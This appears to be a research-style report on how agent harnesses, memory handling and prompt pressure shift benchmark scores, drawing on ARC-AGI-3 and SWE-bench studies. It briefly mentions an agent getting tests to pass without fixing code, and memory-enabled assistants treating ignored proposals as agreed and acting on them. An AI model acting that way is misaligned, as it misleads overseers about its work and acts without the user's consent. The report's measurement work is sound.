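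The token budget with the lowest cost per success suits a firm that wants routine work done. It is a poor limit for tests of dangerous abilities, because the agent may solve the hardest tasks only at much greater expense. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes publishing performance at a range of budgets. A firm could then look up the score at the price it is willing to pay, and a regulator could look up the score at a well-funded attacker's budget.

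Token counts are only a rough measure of price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an output token as two ordinary input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of an ordinary one. Without such weights, a cap on total tokens is stricter for a harness that resends a lot of text. By Liu and Han's figures, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions would use about 1.7 million tokens over 100 steps, two thirds of a 2.5-million-token budget, while mini-SWE-agent's would use 80,000. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. On the circuit-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million.

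An evaluator who records when each attempt succeeded can use one set of runs at a high cap to calculate the score at every lower cap, as long as the agent did not plan its work around the limit. Evaluators can also run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has settled, and indicates that more data is needed when successes are very rare. In trials on public benchmarks, including sets of mathematics and science questions, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. It does not reduce the number of tokens used in a single long attempt, and some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

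## How memory within a task changes results

The history of a long task outgrows the context window however large the token budget is, and the harness determines which parts the model can still see. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra did far better under one harness than under another.

### The games and the score

Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

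The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a typical person who finished the same level:

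level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human figure is 20, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 100% and one that takes 40 scores 25%. Extra credit for beating the human figure is capped. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human figure, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. Within a game, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between them.

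Under these rules, forgetting lowers an agent's score sharply. Suppose an agent forgets what a blue tile does and uses 10 extra moves to find out again, on a level that takes a person 20 moves. Its score for that level drops from 100% to 44%. The agent is also most likely to have forgotten early discoveries by the later levels, which carry the most weight.

### What the original harness kept

At each turn the model received the current grid and replied with an action and any notes it chose to write. The prompt that ARC Prize published in April included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." It did not mention the model's private reasoning, which the harness discarded after every action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking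 behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 grids fit within that limit. One level in the public set takes a person about 50 moves, and an agent may take five times as many. The agent could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before reaching the end.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry context forward along with its action, so scores from before and after the change come from slightly different tests.

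### Retained reasoning and compaction, turn by turn

In a hypothetical game, clicking a red square turns a bridge by 45 degrees. On turn 5, the model works this out in its private reasoning and plans to click twice and then cross, but its reply contains only the first click.

If the harness has discarded the model's reasoning, the model's input on turn 6 shows two grids and a click, and the model has to work out again what the click did and why another might help. With the reasoning retained, the model reads its earlier plan and clicks a second time.

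By turn 60 the context is full. Under truncation, turn 5 disappears, including any reasoning that the harness had retained. Under compaction, a summary takes the place of the old turns, and with luck it says that the red square turns the bridge. The two settings give four combinations:

| | Oldest text dropped | Oldest text summarised |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning discarded** | Recent grids, moves and notes | The same, plus a summary of earlier grids, moves and notes |
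| **Reasoning retained** | Recent grids, moves, notes and reasoning | The same, plus a summary that can also draw on earlier reasoning |

The settings affect each other. Retained reasoning takes up space, so without compaction the harness drops old grids sooner. A summary can preserve the plan from turn 5 only if that plan is still in the context window. OpenAI adds that truncation leaves the window nearly full for much of the run, which can slightly impair the model's performance.

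The original harness used the top-left combination. OpenAI trains its models with the bottom-right one and uses it in ChatGPT and Codex.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games

In July 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Each game counts for 4 points, so the gain equals about six complete games. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

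The token savings fit the turn-by-turn explanation. OpenAI noticed that Sol spent less time thinking before each action once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. If the evaluator had capped output tokens, the run without retained reasoning would have reached the cap much sooner, and the gap in scores could have been wider.

OpenAI reports that both settings helped, but it gives scores only for the top-left and bottom-right combinations in the table. The 25 points could come mostly from retained reasoning, mostly from compaction, or from the two together. Running the other two combinations would show which explanation is right.

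Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games and the original harness. The 38.3% score comes from different games as well as a different harness, and it isn't clear which games are harder. The public set is easier according to the April paper but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but Sol scored higher on the public one.

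The same problem affects The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores can't be used to rank the models. Opus 5's score is official, so it comes from the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model also ran only at "High" reasoning effort because there was little time for testing.

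### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses each company's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, these are compaction and retained reasoning, which OpenAI stores in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's score and run cost with each harness.

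| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

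The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, so they compare results at two different effort levels, maximum and high. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points.

Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model has to work the game out afresh on every turn, so it plausibly gains more from thinking longer. But the Provider Adapter scores were also close to 100%, which left little room for more effort to raise them, and the difference might return on harder games. High effort beat maximum effort by 1.3 points, but that gap isn't meaningful because ARC Prize runs each test once and each semi-private game is worth 1.8 points.

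In the bottom row, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high under the Standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did with low effort. This is possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its reply, which the harness keeps. A model on low effort may think in private instead, and the harness doesn't keep that reasoning.

If reasoning was really off in that row, the model had no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still scored 61.5 points higher. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must then account for the gap. This is one run of one model, and it doesn't show how much retained reasoning adds when there is some to retain.

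The Provider Adapter, the harness with the better memory, also used fewer tokens at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness.

### Which scores belong together

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement on Sol's 7.8% in two months. Both Standard runs used maximum effort, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

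The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness. In that list, OpenAI's models rise from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September.

In November the list gained GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's result came with a provider adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives Standard scores for both models in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

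| Model | Standard | Score on ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

GPT-6.2 leads with the Provider Adapter, and Fable leads under the Standard harness. Fable's 97.72% presumably came from an adapter for Anthropic's models, since it is so far above its Standard score. GPT-6.2's lead is equivalent to little more than one game. Fable's lead of almost 9 points is more substantial, at about five games, though both leads rest on single runs. Fable's lead is some evidence that it does better when both models have only their own notes. It doesn't show which model learns new games better with its memory intact, because both score close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter. For the same reason, the Provider Adapter can no longer be used to measure progress by OpenAI's models on these games, while the Standard harness still can.

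### Should a model have to take its own notes?

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs and lets it decide what to write down. It also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to work under those conditions, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies.

Astra showed skill at taking notes. In one game it recorded controls and their positions in its own shorthand, such as "rotate=(49,18)", and in another it kept a turn counter, its location and the direction it was facing. A model that writes notes like these should lose less when the harness drops old text.

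OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings it uses in its products, because people will use the models that way. Another argument for this is that a low Standard score may reflect a habit from training more than an inability to learn the games, since a model that has always had its reasoning retained has had little need to practise copying its plans into its replies. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a comparison with the human baseline is arguably fairer when the model can too.

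It is also unclear whether the original harness treated different companies' models equally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the same rules would have put OpenAI's model at a greater disadvantage than Anthropic's.

In response to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

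ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, which seems right because they measure different things. The 98.6% is a lower bound on how well Astra can learn these games, whatever its Standard score. The Standard score shows how models cope when they have to manage their own notes. Two months before its July post, OpenAI had accepted that controlled comparisons may use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand.

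### Harnesses that add code

Some higher scores for older models come from harnesses that change much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness ran every game with one model or effort setting, used a stronger one to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Retrying low-scoring games this way raises the score even if the harness does nothing else.

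NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100 inside AVO, NVIDIA's agent system. AVO stores past results and reasoning outside the context window, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against attributing the gap between 100 and the official 30% to AVO, because the effort setting and much else also differed. It also says the run doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

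ARC Prize tried something similar with Astra, using a harness called PRO-LONG that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. These programs are a form of memory, because the model can run them long after it has lost the reasoning that produced them. They also do calculations for the model, which is help the human testers did not have. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

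High scores on public games can also come from a harness designed around those games. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested these on the full public set. With one of these harnesses, built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with 0% without a harness. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with an engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. This objection applies less to retained reasoning and compaction, because neither method contains information about the games.

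### Long attacks and long repairs

Compaction also helps outside puzzle games. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction. These attacks take many steps, and later steps depend on what the agent found earlier. A password from the first machine may open the tenth, and an agent that has lost it may have to break in again or give up. OpenAI concludes that for certain models, testing with a harness that lacks compaction would underestimate what they can do.

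Evaluators who want to compare ways of managing memory usually give each one the same limit on context. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Houston, found that equal limits need not mean equal context. They tested coding agents under five policies for keeping the context below a cap:

- drop the oldest text
- drop the text that the agent has gone longest without using
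- shorten everything past a certain age
- shorten text according to its type, such as source code or test output
- score each item for recency, relevance and importance, and keep the best

All five policies had the same cap on each task. The researchers called two policies matched if the typical amount of managed text in the context differed by no more than 10%. None of the ten pairs matched on all eight tasks that every policy completed. The policy that drops the oldest text and the one that scores each item matched on six of the eight, and differed by up to 18.7% on the other two. A policy that shortens text in large steps can end up well below the cap while another nearly reaches it, so an agent may do better just because it had more text to read.

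The labels on the caps could also mislead. In an earlier round of tests, each cap was a percentage of the full history, with a minimum of 6,000 tokens. Because of that minimum, every pair of runs labelled 25% and 50% had the same cap.

Policies with equal caps can also differ in cost and speed. Across the eight tasks, the scoring policy made 198 model requests for the repairs themselves and another 285 to rate the importance of items. Shortening by type needed 169 extra requests for summaries. Runs with the scoring policy took 67 seconds longer on average than runs that dropped the oldest text. Under a deadline, the slower policy might fail only because it is slower.

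The researchers counted how often the agent repeated an identical tool call, which doesn't show which policy is best at repairing software. A repeat can be wasteful, but it can also be a sensible second test after an edit. On the 15 tasks used for tuning, shortening by type led to 1.6 fewer repeats per task than dropping the oldest text. On eight new tasks, the difference was 0.5, and it came from only two of them. That is too little data to confirm the gain or rule it out.

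The researchers prepared 24 tasks to run under the five policies and an unlimited version, but only eight ran to the end under all six. Thirteen stopped because the smallest context the software could build was still 1 to 78 tokens over the cap, and another three because shortening by type ran out of text to shorten. Even among the eight complete tasks, 38 of the 48 runs hit the 25-step limit. The results therefore cover only the tasks that fit, and may well leave out those that strain memory the most.

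A memory policy can also fail to do what its name suggests. In the earlier tests, the policy meant to drop the least recently used text counted each appearance in the prompt as a use. Text that the harness resent automatically therefore counted as recently used, so the policy dropped text roughly in order of age.

### When memory settings should matter little

Memory settings can't affect a task that takes one step. According to ARC Prize's policy, a model tested on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, the older puzzles in the series, receives a problem and returns an answer grid. There are no earlier turns to forget, so scores on those tests don't depend on how a harness manages the history.

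Truncation and compaction also make no difference while the whole history fits in the window, as it does in many coding tasks. In *Measure Before You Manage*, only 25 of 55 runs with full context reached a tenth step, and only nine reached a twenty-fifth. A harness that discards reasoning after every action, however, has already removed some by the second step.

On longer tasks, the effect of forgetting depends largely on how easily the agent can recover what it has lost. A coding agent that forgets a line of the readme can open the file again, if it remembers that the file exists. This takes one extra step, which a pass rate doesn't measure. In a puzzle game, an agent that forgets what a tile does has to use moves to relearn it, and every extra move lowers its ARC-AGI-3 score. This may be why Liu and Han found almost no difference on coding tasks between harnesses with compaction and one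 without it, while the puzzle games show gaps of 36 points or more.

A long task can also consist of unrelated parts. An agent sorting a thousand customer emails needs only its instructions and the current email, so dropping older text would do no harm as long as the harness kept the instructions. However, a context reset may still change how much effort the model makes, regardless of what it forgets.

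## How memory carried between tasks changes results

Most benchmarks wipe an agent's notes before each new task. With persistent memory, the invoicing agent keeps its note about cents, but whether the note helps with the payroll program depends on four stages:

- **Writing.** The agent, or the memory software attached to it, decides what to record. A note that says only "fixed the invoice totals" has already lost the useful fact.
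- **Storing.** The note has to survive until the agent needs it. A later clean-up might delete it, or leave it unchanged after the firm switches to whole euros.
- **Retrieving.** A search for "payroll" may return ten notes about payroll and miss the one about invoices.
- **Using.** The model has the note in its context but ignores it, or applies it to a program that uses a different unit.

A failure at any stage can produce the same wrong payroll totals, but the fix depends on the stage. Improving the search won't help if the agent never wrote the fact down, nor will using a stronger model if the note never reaches it.

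### Finding the stage that failed

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates these failures. The researchers generated long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant, then asked about facts the user had mentioned. In one history, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while another person, Alex, has an app that works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, six of seven memory systems gave StarlingBank as the user's banking service.

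To locate the error, the researchers ask the same question under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| As built | Whatever the system wrote and retrieved |
| Correct retrieval | The relevant items from the system's own store |
| Correct writing and retrieval | The relevant passages from the original conversations |

The correct evidence includes the competing facts, so the model still has to tell ZephyrBank from StarlingBank. Suppose accuracy is 60% with the system as built, 75% with correct retrieval and 95% with the original passages. Errors in retrieval then account for 15 points, errors in writing notes for 20, and errors in using the evidence for the remaining 5. This breakdown counts a note that the system wrote and later lost as a writing error, so storage needs its own test. To test storage, the researchers replace the model that maintains the memory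 partway through a history and compare the result with a run that keeps the same model.

Correct retrieval fixed the StarlingBank answer in three of the six systems. The other three answered correctly only when given the original passages. Mem0, one of this second group, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. Zhu and colleagues present the method as a diagnosis that suggests where to look, not as exact proof of cause.

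None of the ten memory systems did best on every kind of failure. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, MemoryOS still held every sampled fact after 50 sessions, but it gave an outdated value for 85% of the facts that had changed. A system that repeatedly merged old sessions into a summary gave outdated values for only 4%, but it had lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

The best choice of memory also depended on the model. The table shows accuracy on unchanged facts after 50 sessions:

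| What the model works from | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| A notebook the model writes itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| The full history in the context window | 8% | 94% | 97% |

The search system scored 39 points higher than the notebook with the oldest model, but 25 points lower with GPT-6 Luna. A better model improves the notebook because it both writes and reads the notes, whereas in the search system it only reads what the search finds. The two newer models did best with no memory system, but that only works while the history fits in the context window, and these histories were only about 122,000 tokens long.

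### When memory raises one score and lowers another

GPT-6 Luna got only 2 to 3% of the questions wrong when it was given the original passages after 50 sessions. But the model could tell from each question which fact to find. Using memory is harder when the agent has to decide whether a remembered statement allows it to act.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal assistants. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept any future invitation for a time when the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or changes the subject by asking about grass stains. When an invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it only if the user agreed to the offer, and otherwise ask.

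The researchers ran an assistant called OpenJarvis with its memory on and off. With Qwen3.8-Flash as the model, it acted appropriately in these shares of cases:

| What happened earlier | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| The user agreed | 16% | 29% |
| The user agreed, then changed the arrangement | 26% | 63% |
| The user agreed, but only for other situations | 78% | 66% |
| The user ignored the proposal | 76% | 66% |
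| The assistant made no proposal | 78% | 78% |
| All cases | 55% | 60% |

With memory, the assistant scored 5 points higher overall but 10 and 12 points lower in the cases where it should have held back. Without memory, it asked for confirmation more often, which is right when the user never agreed but annoying when they did. Turning memory on raised the share of ignored proposals that the assistant carried out by 4 to 14 points across two assistants and two models.

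Some of the errors occur when the assistants write to memory. When they stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86 to 100% of cases. But accurate records would not prevent every error. In a separate test, four models could see the complete conversations, yet they handled both the accepted and the ignored version of a scenario correctly at most 14% of the time. In 71% of the errors, the models had access to the evidence they needed.

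### Does past work on a repository help?

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a coding agent benefits from its earlier work on a project. It uses 344 target tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each paired with earlier tasks from the same project. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with compaction switched off, worked through the earlier tasks in date order, then attempted the target task three times with its memory frozen.

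The researchers tested an agent without memory and under six memory conditions. Five conditions used memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem), and the sixth put the full records of the earlier attempts into the context. The test covered 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 of the 211 that it usually solved. For the baseline, the researchers ran the agent without memory again instead of reusing the runs that they had used to choose the tasks. This matters because an agent tends to do better on its next attempt at tasks chosen for its failures, even if nothing changes.

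The table averages the five memory systems. Its last column weights the two groups by their share of the 344 tasks.

| Earlier tasks supplied | Usually failed | Usually solved | Estimated overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 94.0% | – |
| Related tasks only | 39.9% | 94.9% | +2.3 points |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 38.8% | 93.5% | +1.0 |
| A longer project history | 40.0% | 93.3% | +1.4 |

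Memory of past work raised scores on the harder tasks, by as much as 7 points with Claude-Mem. On the easier tasks, unrelated history may have lowered scores slightly. Chance could account for much of the overall changes, since they are small and the easier group has only 50 tasks.

Averages also hide changes on individual tasks. In each memory condition, 10 to 13% of the harder tasks went from failed to solved, and 5 to 10% went from solved to failed. Some results would also change if the agent were rerun without memory, so Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without memory. They found 115 failures in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent applied a fix from an earlier task to the wrong component, sometimes after finding the right file.

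The full records changed how the agent worked more than how often it succeeded. With a longer project history, they cut the average number of steps on the harder tasks from 185 to 113, but raised input from 6 million tokens to 33 million. The full records would therefore help under a tight step limit but hurt under a tight token budget.

### Five hundred tasks with almost no effect

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (November 2026) tested an agent on a less selective stream of work. The agent, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-6 Luna, attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks one after another, switching between 12 projects. They ran the sequence four times without memory and four times with each of four memory set-ups. Of these, Mem0 and TencentDB started empty and added memories as the agent worked, while MemGovern used a fixed library of notes on past repairs.

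| Memory | Pass rate | Difference in points (95% interval) | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – | – |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | +0.40 (−0.70 to 1.50) | 9% |
| Mem0, one project at a time | 72.8% | −0.20 (−1.50 to 1.05) | 38% |
| Mem0, sharing between projects allowed | 72.7% | −0.25 (−1.55 to 1.00) | 38% |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | −0.30 (−1.50 to 0.85) | 293% |

The four runs without memory scored between 71.8% and 75.0%, and all 16 runs with memory fell inside that range. An evaluator who ran each setup once could have reported a gain or loss of about 3 points from chance alone. The increase in cost is clearer. TencentDB quadrupled the price of a task, but only from about half a cent to two cents.

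Most of the stored material never affected the work. On average, 72 to 99% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, and the agent left 51 to 80% of the relevant ones unused. When the agent acted on an entry, the result was helpful in 421 cases, harmful in 16, and neutral or unclear in 277. But 68% of the attempts with helpful memory were on tasks that the agent had solved in every run without memory, so memory could not turn a failure into a pass. Another AI model made these ratings, and Xu and colleagues have not measured how well it agrees with human judges.

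The two coding studies' findings are compatible. MemDev-Bench deliberately supplied related work, but the estimated overall gain was still only 1 to 2 points. The other study used a stream that mixed 12 projects, which gives memory fewer chances to help. The studies also used different models and harnesses.

### Order, dependence and leaks

The order of tasks affects an agent's results only if the agent keeps its notes from one task to the next, because its result on the fortieth task then depends on what happened in the first thirty-nine.

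Suppose the invoicing firm needs repairs to its invoicing, payroll and tax report programs. All three store amounts in cents, but only the invoicing program has a readme documenting this. An agent without memory passes the first task and fails the other two.

| Order | Invoices | Payroll | Tax report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, payroll, tax report | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Tax report, payroll, invoices | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 of 3 |

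In the first order, the agent learns about cents at the start and uses the note twice, but in the reverse order it learns too late. Averaged over all six possible orders, it would pass 2 of 3. An evaluator who used only one order might report that memory tripled the score or that it had no effect, and rerunning that order would give the same result. The reverse order could score 0 if the agent wrongly noted that amounts were in euros and trusted that note over the readme. Whether an agent learns that it failed is therefore another test condition. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which the software that updates the memory may or may not receive the score.

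Measured order effects are usually smaller than in this example. *EASE* (2026) reports pass rates from 54.2% to 57.5% over six orders of the same 120 household tasks. That is a difference of four tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could also produce. On a similar test, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 to task order and 1.1 to the model's random choices. Comparing runs with and without memory helps show whether memory causes the order effect. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) makes this comparison for a system that predicts the next step of an agent's work. Without memory, reordering the tasks changed prediction accuracy by less than 1 point on five of six benchmarks. With memory, accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 38.0% when similar tasks came together to 42.4% when they were shuffled.

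Dependence also makes the usual error bars too narrow. If the results of any two tasks in a stream of n have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the pass rate = variance for independent tasks × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the standard error is about 2.4 times what it would be if the results were independent. Xu and colleagues say their intervals don't model this dependence, and they used the same task order throughout. Their runs with memory varied no more than those without it, which suggests the dependence was weak, though four runs per set-up is a small sample.

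Memory can also leak solutions. If an evaluator repeats a benchmark without wiping the agent's notes, the agent has already seen the tasks. A library of notes prepared in advance can also contain solutions. Some of MemGovern's notes came from earlier attempts to fix the same bugs that were in the test, and one contained advice that matched the official fix. Another described a fix that the project's developers had rejected, and it misled the agent in all four runs. For MemDev-Bench, Chen and colleagues used only earlier work, and human reviewers removed anything that revealed the solution. They also blocked web access, because an agent without memory scored 93% with it and 73% without it.

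### Which comparison answers which question

| Memory at the start of each task | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Empty | What can this agent do on a task by itself? |
| Fixed: the same saved copy every time | Does this particular store of experience help? |
| Built during the test | Does the agent get better, or worse, as it works? |

Starting each task with an empty memory is a good way to compare models, because no task affects another. But the resulting scores can mislead a firm that plans to keep the same assistant for a year.

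With a fixed memory, evaluators can keep tasks separate and still test what the agent has stored. They can also compare memory designs, if each one starts from the same past work. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), for example, every design received the same 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at household tasks. The result depends on what evaluators put in the memory, and in MemDev-Bench it differed between related and unrelated history.

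Letting an agent build its memory during the test comes closest to long-term use, but the evaluator has to repeat the whole sequence of tasks in several orders. Each order also needs a run without memory, because later tasks may simply be easier. *PAST-Bench* (2026) warns that even a real gain on later tasks may not come from the memory feature credited with it.

*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) combines the last two approaches. It saves copies of the memory at several points in the stream and tests each copy on tasks the agent hasn't seen, then returns to old tasks to check whether the agent has got worse at them. These tests can distinguish notes that help with new tasks from notes that only help the agent repeat old ones. The method needs many more model calls, and most of the paper's main experiments still used a single task order.

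## How pressure changes results

A client's threat to sue could change the invoicing agent's score even though the program stays the same. The agent might work more carefully or more hastily, and so repair more or fewer programs. Or it might repair no more than before but get the tests to pass without fixing the program. Researchers have mostly studied the first effect with single questions and the second with agents that can edit files.

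### Threats, emotions and accuracy

In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt for each of seven tactics that psychologists have catalogued in workplaces, including flattery, appeals to friendship, offers of credit and pressure. They added a second version of the pressure prompt and a neutral prompt. Five open-weight models then wrote about 123,000 programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competition-style problems, and about 57,000 repairs for 485 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

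In the pressure prompt, the user tells the model that it must complete the task, promises to watch it work, and warns of "very negative consequences" if the result falls short. On LiveCodeBench, both versions of this prompt lowered the share of correct programs compared with the neutral prompt. The drop was at most 0.25 standard deviations, which would be about 12 percentage points for a model that solves half the problems. The other six tactics made no significant difference to correctness. Overall, the choice of tactic explained only about 1.5% of the variation in correctness that remained after accounting for other factors. Pressure also led to more warnings from a tool that scans code for security flaws.

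On the SWE-bench bugs, no tactic had a significant effect on correctness, while the choice of model had a large one. Real repairs may be less sensitive to tone, but the test was also weaker, because the models had to write each patch in a single reply and the smallest model produced valid Python only 28% of the time. Measurements also changed by an average of 27% between repeat runs, compared with about 1% on LiveCodeBench, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

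Expressions of emotion seem to affect scores even less than threats do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short sentence before each question in which the user expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" for fear. Across six benchmarks, including medical exams and reading tests, most changes in accuracy were close to zero and no emotion helped consistently. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

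The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is for versions in which the researchers also reworded the question.

| Model | No emotion | Range over six emotions | Lowest with the question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 94.6% to 95.4% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9% to 94.9% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.6% to 95.1% | 87.2% |
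| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.7% to 94.2% | 86.7% |

Only GPT-OSS's score changed by more than half a point in response to an added sentence, and its largest drop was 1.8 points, when the sentence expressed anger. Rewording the question lowered every model's score by about 7 or 8 points in the worst case, perhaps because some of the new versions were harder to follow. Stronger wording made little further difference; on the medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had much the same effect as "I am angry".

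The average effect can be small even when the effects on individual questions are larger. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and on five benchmarks it matched or beat the average result of using one emotion throughout. That average is easy to beat, but the result suggests that gains on some questions and losses on others partly cancel out.

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports that threats can improve a model's work by up to 1,336%, but none of its 11 measures checks whether an answer is correct. The study collected 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The 1,336% figure is an increase in formal language when Claude evaluated policies, and the "threat" was a reminder of responsibility along the lines of "you are the expert". Another threat made the answer to a Python sorting task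 14 times as long.

Even by those measures, only 5.2% of responses improved, and about a third of the conditions showed significant harm, such as less certain wording. A grader that favours long, formal answers might well give a threatened model higher marks. But Samancioglu's results provide no evidence that a threatened model solves more tasks, and on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer.

### What to compare a threat with

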